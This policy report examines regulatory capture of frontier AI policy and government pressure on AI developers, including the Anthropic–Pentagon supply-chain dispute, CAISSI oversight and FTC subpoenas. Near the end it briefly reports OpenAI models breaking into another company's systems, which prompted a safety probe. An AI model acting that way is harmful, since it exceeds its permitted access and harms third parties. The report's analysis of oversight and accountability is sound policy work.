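Their definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full, is stricter. To count as captured, regulation must be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture therefore needs to explain what the public interest is, show that regulation has repeatedly departed from it in the industry's favour, and show that the industry deliberately caused those departures. The definition excludes bad rules that officials wrote through incompetence, and rules that companies lobbied for but that also serve the public.

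The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes Congress has passed, so that capture means bending policy away from the statute's purpose. He also treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. The statutory standard works well for an agency with a clear legal mission, such as approving safe drugs, but badly for American frontier AI policy, which rests mostly on executive orders and voluntary agreements, with no federal statute to measure them against.

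### Too much regulation, or too little

Stigler's version of capture produces rules that are too strict for newcomers. In AI policy, people raised it most often after May 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models. Critics replied that OpenAI wanted to keep out smaller rivals and free models.

Regulation can favour large companies even when nobody acts in bad faith. If a hypothetical licence cost $20 million a year in staff and tests, a company with sales of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its sales on it, while a company with sales of $200 million would spend 10%. The economist Sam Peltzman, discussed in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), makes the same point about rules that may well be worth having. He notes that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe much more easily than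 small ones, and that the American bank reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technologies to general law, such as negligence and fraud, because the largest technology firms are likely to shape any rule written specifically for those technologies.

How far this applies to frontier AI depends on the rule's threshold. A $20 million licence will not stop a company that can pay a billion dollars for a training run, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of their duties. But Ball points out that a threshold based on a model's characteristics covers more companies every year, because today's frontier model is soon ordinary. Small firms that could never have afforded to train such a model when it was at the frontier then have to comply.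 Developers that publish their weights could not comply at all with a licence that required them to be able to withdraw a model. Strict licensing could therefore entrench the leaders even if nobody intended it to, and a legislature that wants licences should raise the threshold regularly and write separate terms for open models.

The opposite form of capture leaves rules weak, unenforced or unwritten. The industry gains by avoiding costs, and the public loses protection instead of choice. This form also needs a different remedy. Someone worried about barriers to entry will want fewer and simpler rules, but so will a company hoping for weak ones. Accusations of capture are therefore useful to companies, and *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) questions whether some of these accusations are sincere for that reason.

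The same rule can benefit both the public and large companies. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They then spend nothing extra, while their competitors have to catch up. SB 53 fits this description fairly well, although its revenue threshold protects small competitors and the law gave the public new information and legal remedies.

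### What seventeen interviews found

Wei and colleagues studied how the AI industry influences American policy, often in private. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, including four in Europe. They promised anonymity and did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Two researchers sorted the answers independently, and the other two settled disagreements.

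| Channel | Interviews that named it as important, out of 17 | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies frame regulation as a gift to China, or publish safety policies that become the starting point for rules |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university labs and lend them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about models and publicise flattering ones |
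| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives and to "builders" |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Donations came up in four interviews, but Wagner's mechanism, swamping officials with information, came up in only one. That fits what Tran and colleagues found in the comments. AI companies seem to gain more from what officials can't find out than from sending them large amounts of information.

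Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought developers did not yet have this goal because they had hardly begun to make money. That reason is weaker now that the leading developers earn billions of dollars a year from their models.

According to the former staffer in the study, companies shape the agenda by arguing in the "technical weeds", where they like to operate because they know more than anyone else. A question about how much risk the public should accept then becomes a question about test design, and groups without engineers have nothing to contribute. But the technical questions are often real, and nobody can write a good rule on uplift studies without working through them.

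These counts measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changes policy. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels before asking which mattered, so the answers partly reflect the researchers' own list. The sample was small and not random. It excluded current employees of AI developers, which made candour easier but left out the people who know best what the companies intend. The interviews also took place before SB 53, the Action Plan and the Accord. Expert opinion can suggest where to investigate, but it can't establish that capture has occurred, and most of the interviewees did not believe that it had. Between them they named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they did not agree on what capture would divert regulation from.

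Later work on agenda-setting has a similar gap. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, in which 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony, and found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. People from the industry do not always speak for it, though. At the last hearing, which was for insiders, former OpenAI staff criticised the company. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a project that searched news coverage of large AI events for 27 known patterns of corporate capture. News stories are a reasonable source of examples of companies trying to influence policy, but they rarely show whether the attempt changed a rule.

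### Safety research as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety research can work as a form of lobbying. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing software, which distinguished between avoiding a law and changing it as ways to reduce its burden. Training on encrypted or artificially generated data, for example, may help a company avoid privacy law because it can argue that it never handled anyone's personal information. Yew and Judge think that safety tests help companies change existing laws or prevent new ones.

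Yew and Judge argue that companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, so the public can rely on voluntary promises to add safeguards at that point. Companies also describe the science of testing as "nascent", and therefore too new for binding rules. In their account, companies then pay for academic research to improve the science and support the government testing institutes, and the involvement of universities and governments makes the voluntary system look more trustworthy. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land in a controlled way so that a larger fire runs out of fuel.

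The quotations Yew and Judge collect are evidence that companies have argued this way. In 2023 OpenAI urged the US government to focus on maturing "nascent" evaluation practices. Writing about SB 1047 in 2024, Dario Amodei gave the immaturity of the science as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2021 Google told the European Commission that the AI Act should not cover open-source software, and the final Act partially exempted it. Yew and Judge also quote Anthropic's assurance that its first Responsible Scaling Policy, when published, would not alter current uses of its product.

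They argue only about the effect, and do not claim that the tests are useless or that companies run them in bad faith. Even if their argument is entirely right, it does not show the intent that Carpenter and Moss require for capture. The effect also varies. SB 53 and the EU code both turned voluntary testing frameworks into legal duties, and in November 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory testing based on the same science he had called immature two years earlier.

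Still, it is hard to reconcile companies' use of test results as reassurance with their claim that testing is "nascent". If a test is good enough for a company to decide that a model is safe to sell, it is good enough for a regulator to demand the result, and a company should not reassure people with a test that falls short of that standard. Officials should ask any company that uses the word "nascent" whether it objects only to writing one test method into law, or also to disclosure, independent checking or liability.

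### Money, jobs and access

In 2023, 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington worked for industry, and the total number of AI lobbyists was 120% higher than the year before, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels that year, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered were with industry. Spending by the specialist developers then grew quickly from a low base. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and roughly $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 to roughly $3 million over the same years. Meta spent over $24 million in 2024, but that figure covers its lobbying on all subjects, including children's safety and taxes.

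These totals are small compared with what the companies spend on computing, and they leave out advertising, grants to think tanks and most conversations between chief executives and politicians. The totals are better evidence of how interested the companies are than of how much they achieve.

Election spending is larger. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who was acting in a personal capacity, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants a single light federal law to replace state ones. It reported raising $125 million by the end of that year. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own committees for state elections. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had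 sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

An attack on one legislator can discourage others whether or not it succeeds. One of Wei and colleagues' experts noticed this in 2023, when Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund opponents of what it considered misguided regulation, and many officials took this as a threat against anyone who regulated general-purpose AI at all. The rivalry between the two groups is evidence against a united industry capturing Congress. It is less helpful to voters, who may find that AI money funds both sides of the argument about AI. Leading the Future began weeks after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a freeze on state AI laws, so the spending seems to have followed a defeat, and the amount spent doesn't show that the donors usually get their way.

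People move in both directions between companies and governments. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025 soon after leaving the government. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft that October, on condition that he did not lobby the British government for them. He said he would give the money to charity. Cédric O, a former French minister, helped found Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act that would have benefited the company. In the other direction, UK AISI recruited its chief scientist from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer from OpenAI, and would probably know much less about frontier models without them.

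It is easy to read too much into moves from government to industry. According to one of the interviews, a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then leader of the Senate, left to work on policy for Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. But the two were Satya Nadella and Bill Gates, whom a senator might have invited without any influence from the aide.

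Better evidence comes from patents. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. This effect can be measured because each examiner makes many comparable decisions. It would be harder to measure among AI officials, who make few decisions, almost none of which the public sees.

Testers' reliance on developers for access may matter more than money or jobs, because it is part of how the testing works. CAISSI and UK AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and Anthropic showed in September 2026 that a developer can decline. A tester that expects to need access to the next model has a reason to soften its findings on this one, or to let the company decide what the public learns. Yew and Judge suspect that the institutes' job is shifting from checking safety to reassuring the public about a private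 system. There is no public evidence that either institute has softened a finding, and UK AISI published an unflattering account of how Mythos 5 behaved in the institute's own test. But outsiders couldn't easily detect softening, particularly in the United States, where the reports on individual models have stopped.

### A test case: the order of May 2026

President Trump rejected a draft order on frontier models hours before he was due to sign it. Twelve days later he signed a version that cut the government's maximum period of early access from 90 days to 30. The table sets out what would have to be shown for this to count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition.

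| Requirement | What the public record shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A departure from the public interest | Testers got less time | A reason to think 90 days was right. No statute sets a standard, and a long review also delays useful products and defences |
| A benefit to the industry | Companies had wanted a shorter period | Little, though some had asked for 14 days and did not get it |
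| Intent and action by the industry | Reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, raised concerns | Evidence of what companies asked him or the president to do, and whether it changed the number |
| A consistent or repeated pattern | One rewrite | Similar changes elsewhere |

The second row is fairly well supported, and the others are not. Sacks may have been giving his own long-held public opinion, and the account of his role comes from BGR, a lobbying firm relaying reports. The rewrite also left the government with nearly everything else in the draft, including the NSA's power to decide which models are covered. Ten days after signing, the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models off the market. A government would be unlikely to do that to a company that had captured it, although it might do it to a company its allies disliked.

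Stronger evidence of capture would have to come from what the administration did next. It let Anthropic, OpenAI and Google comment on the draft framework, showed the result only to participating companies and stopped publishing test reports. These actions look more like a pattern, since each kept the public from seeing how the government deals with the industry. But officials also benefit from secrecy, and no document has surfaced in which a company asked for it.

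The episode shows that people close to the industry could get a presidential order stopped within hours, and that the final text moved towards what companies wanted. It doesn't show that the companies caused the change or that the public is worse off. The drafts from those twelve days, a list of the people who called the White House and any memo explaining the choice of 30 days would do much to settle the matter.

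### Would the remedies work?

**Public records.** The figure for meetings in Brussels is available because senior Commission officials must publish theirs. American lobbying reports name the agency a company contacted but not the official, the date or the request. A public log of those details, along with the documents companies hand over, would let outsiders test claims like the one about the May order. The log should start before officials write a first draft, because an expert on EU policy told Wei and colleagues that this stage may matter most. There is little evidence that disclosure reduces influence. Most of the interviewees doubted it would be enough, and one expected a register of meetings to be only slightly effective. A log would mostly help outsiders see how companies influence officials, but it takes so little effort that this is reason enough to keep one.

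Expertise inside government limits capture because officials who can run their own tests depend less on a company's interpretation of test results. Rost gives the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, the top rating for accountability in its oversight of AI products. The FDA reviews evidence before products are sold, collects reports of harm in a public database and can order recalls, and its staff can still understand most of the narrow systems they approve. This is one analyst's rating, and expertise doesn't fully explain it, because the FDA also has legal powers that CAISSI lacks. Expert staff also need a right of access to AI systems in order to test them.

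Technical staff are also open to influence. Companies have paid for government posts that had no budget, and the former congressional staffer quoted earlier thought that having more technical experts in an office made the strictest forms of regulation less likely. That could be because of capture or because the strictest proposals were bad. Governments can avoid guessing which by paying for the posts themselves.

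**Cooling-off periods** bar former officials from lobbying or joining a regulated company for a year or more. The patent study supports the reasoning behind them, because an examiner who can't take a job at a firm has less to gain from pleasing it. But Marc Law and Cheryl Long found that utility commissioners in American states with such laws, though less likely to join the industry afterwards, also had less expertise and served shorter terms. This is a serious problem for AI, since a good evaluator can earn several times a government salary and may refuse a post that restricts where they can work next. A ban on lobbying one's old agency, and on handling a company's affairs while negotiating a job with it, would deal with the worst conflicts, while a general ban on working in AI would probably leave the testing centres without staff.

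**Funded seats for public-interest groups.** Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed the best-developed version of this idea in the early 1990s and called it tripartism. They argued that a regulator and a company both do better when the company obeys willingly and the regulator doesn't punish every slip. This cooperation grows when the same people meet repeatedly, trust each other and have discretion, but so does capture. Rotating officials or removing their discretion would prevent capture but ruin the cooperation.

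Ayres and Braithwaite proposed adding a public-interest group as a third party, with all the information the regulator gets, a seat in the negotiations and the same right to take the company to court. If the regulator overlooked a violation, the group could act on it, so a company would gain much less by capturing the regulator. Because the company might then capture the group, they wanted other groups to be free to compete for its place. They also accepted that a zealous group could spoil useful cooperation by punishing every violation.

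Nobody has tried the full model on AI, but its parts have been tried in electricity regulation. California makes utilities pay the costs of groups that contribute substantially to a decision. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that American regulators allowed electricity companies lower profits where an official consumer advocate took part. That is encouraging, though AI safety is a less simple goal than lower bills. It would also be impossible to share classified benchmarks or working jailbreaks with a third party. A realistic start would be to give one or two funded groups cleared staff, a seat when officials and companies negotiate a framework, and the right to publish a dissent. Such a group could have objected in August 2026, when only companies were present.

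**Several competing overseers.** When several bodies oversee a company, it has to win over each of them to get lenient treatment, but competition between the bodies may also encourage them to be lenient. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model to study this among private regulators that AI companies would hire. In the model, if the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies learn to adjust their conduct to the amount of checking, and good regulators have little reason to improve their methods. It works better to pay every regulator by default and withhold the money from any that misses something it should have found. The result is about hypothetical companies and assumes that the government eventually learns what the regulator missed.

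Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared how the two judged the same banks and found that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating about twice as often. The rotation exposed the state supervisors' leniency and kept banks from avoiding the stricter federal examiners. But before the 2008 crisis, banks could get a different supervisor by changing their charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide did so in 2007, moving to an agency that Congress later abolished.

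Frontier developers are closer to Countrywide's position, because they can admit one institute and refuse another, as Anthropic did, and they pick their own embedded assessors. If CAISI and UK AISI took turns leading the examination of each developer's major models, on a schedule the developer did not set, both governments would see any persistent difference between their findings. This would require the developers' agreement or a law, and CAISI would have to share results with UK AISI again, as it did in 2024.

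## How governments can misuse the relationship

Having two governments examine each model would also give developers some protection from either one. A government could use its access, contracts and informal influence to control a company beyond what the law allows, which is the opposite of regulatory capture. Lawyers call informal pressure of this kind jawboning.

### The levers

| Lever | Ordinary use | Misuse |
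|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Choosing the supplier that best meets an agency's needs | Cancelling unrelated contracts, or telling contractors to drop the company too |
| Export controls and security designations | Keeping dangerous technology from adversaries, and saboteurs out of military systems | Shutting a company out of a market because of a dispute about something else |
| Investigations | Finding out whether a company broke the law | Imposing costs and bad publicity, whatever the investigators find |
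| Classified help | Telling developers which threats to test for | Helping only the companies that cooperate on other matters |
| Public threats | Warning of real legal consequences | Frightening customers and investors without making a decision that a court could review |

Each of these powers has legitimate uses, so misuse is hard to prove. The best evidence is usually that a measure doesn't fit the problem it is supposed to solve. The June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, may have been a sound response to a security problem, but outsiders know too little about the problem to judge whether they were.

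### When a voluntary test becomes a condition of sale

A test that is voluntary under a developer's agreement can become compulsory in practice if one agency tests models and others buy them. This requires no change in the law and no threat from the tester. CAISI already supports evaluations for the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency. Suppose agencies start buying only models that CAISI has tested, and a hypothetical developer earns $10 billion a year, including $200 million from federal agencies and $3 billion from companies that also sell to the government. Refusing the test would put 2% of the developer's revenue at risk, or 32% if the government also told its contractors to use only tested models.

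The law firm Ropes & Gray expected the executive order of June 2026 to have a similar effect, because voluntary schemes that most of an industry joins tend to become the expected standard of care. The order also directs CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, to help hospitals, community banks and utilities get access to covered frontier models. If a developer stays out of the framework, these customers may have an official route to its rivals' models but not to its own.

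A government buying AI systems is entitled to ask for a test, and a published requirement that applies to every supplier is fair. Officials abuse this position when they use the test, or the sales that depend on it, to get something unrelated from the developer.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute in early 2026 involved several of these levers at once. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on undisputed facts.

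American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, accepted those terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

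That autumn the department asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that legislators had not written surveillance law with AI in mind.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Anthropic's executives and gave them three days to agree to supply it without restrictions. If they refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

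Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the changeover. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

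The contractor ban was the strongest of these measures. Losing the defence agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

### The government's reasons

The department argued that it could not trust a supplier that wanted to limit lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo that AI models are vulnerable to manipulation and that the company could alter Claude's behaviour during a war. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception for a prohibited use. An Anthropic executive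 had also asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, though Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

The point about telephone calls is strong, because no commander should have to call a supplier during an attack. The rest of the case was less convincing in Lin's court. Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. But the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands.

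The timing also suggests that officials decided first and found reasons afterwards. Michael's memo is dated one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two different laws.

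| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Measures at issue | The government-wide ban, the contractor ban and a designation under a 2010 law | An exclusion under a 2018 supply chain law |
| First decision | 26 March: blocked the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |
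| Main reason for the measures, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of contract terms |

Lin found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech and that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond. The 2010 law covers adversaries who might sabotage a military system, and she ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description. She stressed that the department could still choose any supplier it liked.

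The appeals court gave the government much more latitude. It refused to suspend the exclusion and described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" to one company during an active military conflict (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority did not accept that the department was punishing speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic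 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

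The rulings concern different laws and measures, so they conflict less than they appear to. Together, they let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but do not let the president ban it across the government or Hegseth ban it from contractors' other business. This is close to sensible, since a military should be free to drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes but has no good reason to care which chatbot a contractor uses for non-defence work such as payroll.

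The designation itself should worry other developers. The legal blog Notice & Comment points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, but instead chose a rarely used security law. Under the appeals court's ruling, a company can receive a label meant for security threats after a disagreement over contract terms. The trade group CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

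Goodwill gave Anthropic very little protection. Its government customers had praised Claude for two years, but the relationship broke down within four days of the February meeting. It partly recovered almost as fast, and by April senior White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos with Amodei and the press was reporting that the NSA had started using the model. In June the administration put export controls on the next Mythos. No company can plan around a relationship that changes this quickly. Anthropic also could not count on its rivals to take the same position. According to a news report in the court record, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

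### Should companies have any say in how a military uses AI?

The best argument against Anthropic's position is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's agenda, makes a careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He agrees with Lin that the words "national security" should not end judicial review, and accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. A company could set limits that most people would dislike, such as refusing to help defend a particular ally.

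Anthropic replies that it was declining to sell something, which is different from deciding how to fight. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth himself said the department had many other suppliers to choose from. A manufacturer also knows things about its product that a general may not, and a warning that a model is too unreliable to kill unsupervised is partly a technical judgement. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, was among the former officials who supported a rehearing.

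The reply is persuasive as long as the government has alternatives. It would be much weaker if only one company had a model that could stop a serious attack. Even then, the government should compel that company only under a law that Congress passed for the purpose, with compensation and a judge to hear objections. An elected government's authority has legal limits, and a deadline backed by two contradictory threats is a poor way to use it.

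Anthropic should still drop the idea of granting exceptions by telephone. A military knows what it is buying when the limits are fixed. If the company can waive them case by case, its executives become involved in operations, which is what Thayer fears.

### A testing centre that answers to the White House

On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who wanted anonymity to protect current staff. The change may have begun much earlier. The October report that Reuters relayed, about three CAISSI officials moving to the White House, also said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two presidential advisers about six months earlier to help run the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs science policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National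 Cyber Director.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science council. Some supporters of the arrangement think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which is plausible for such a small office.

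Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Officials could equally use the findings against a company. The White House was fighting Anthropic in court while CAISSI had an agreement to test Anthropic's models. An adviser who sees a test result early could use it to justify an export restriction or tell a favoured company about a rival's weakness. No public evidence shows that anyone has done either, and a president may ordinarily direct the staff of an executive agency. But an informal reporting line leaves few records, so evidence of misuse would be hard to find.

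A developer that gives CAISI a model without safeguards is trusting the White House as well as the evaluators. The evaluators' professionalism is some reassurance, but they don't control who reads their work.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of about 50 pages each, asking for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, without naming the companies. At that point the commission was still gathering evidence.

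The commission has the power to investigate unfair or deceptive conduct, and it said that more organisations would receive demands later. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". Anthropic told prospective investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. The demand for testimony came on the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to those investors.

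This looks more like ordinary enforcement than the Pentagon's measures did. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, and Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own. A consumer agency that ignored such events would be neglecting its job. The timing may be a coincidence. The main reason for suspicion is that the FTC's chairman also helps lead the president's AI task force, which asks the same companies to cooperate voluntarily.

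The commission's next steps should make its motives easier to judge. If it is investigating conduct rather than retaliating, it should ask Meta similar questions, since Meta has also disclosed an incident. It should keep its questions close to what companies told their customers. If it finds nothing, it should say so publicly, because an investigation that never formally ends can pressure a company as much as a fine.

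Even a fair investigation makes developers warier of volunteering information about near misses, so officials can't rely on goodwill either.

### What would protect a company

Written terms help most when they cover how the relationship ends. Anthropic's two restrictions were in its contract, but the department still used emergency powers when it wanted to leave. An agreed handover, with perhaps six months of continued service, would have removed much of the excuse for using those powers. An agreement on testing should specify which offices may see the results and what they may use them for, and require the government to tell the company about any wider use.

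Publishing red lines is risky. On Lin's reading, Anthropic's public stand provoked the punishment, but it also gave the company its strongest legal claim, because the Constitution protects speech better than a bargaining position. Publishing limits before signing a contract also makes it harder for officials to call them a betrayal later. Several developers could adopt the same limits, but each should do so independently, because a joint refusal to sell might raise antitrust problems.

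Courts protected Anthropic only partly. Lin blocked the measures 17 days after the company sued, but her final ruling took until August and the other case is still open. A start-up that lost most of its customers in March might not have lasted that long. Anthropic warned in its petition that the appeals court's decision leaves companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Informal requests are also harder to challenge in court. When the government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, OpenAI agreed, and there was no order to challenge. Informal threats can be illegal, and in 2024 the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association sue a New York official for pressing insurers to drop the group. But a company has to be willing to sue an official it will need to work with again. Developers should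 at least ask officials to put every informal request in writing.

A testing body with its own statute would be harder to misuse. The Commerce Department created CAISI, so an administration can rename it, move its staff or stop its reports without asking Congress. A statute could give it a separate budget, a duty to send its findings to the developer and to Congress at the same time, and a ban on sharing them with agencies that are in a dispute with the developer. Protecting its director from dismissal would be harder, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the single head of the federal consumer finance agency. Congress could instead have its own Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term, audit CAISI's tests each year.

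Agreements with more than one government give a company a second opinion and a second market. If Washington called a model dangerous for political reasons, a British test that found otherwise would be awkward for Washington. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, writes that the dispute could not have taken the same form in Europe. This protection is limited because the American government can restrict foreigners' access to an American model, as it did in June, and much of the classified help comes only from Washington. Other governments may also misuse what they learn, so each agreement should forbid passing results to another state without the developer's consent. A company also has to maintain its relationship with the second government. Anthropic refused a British pre-release test in September, the same month that the appeals court ruled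 for the Pentagon.
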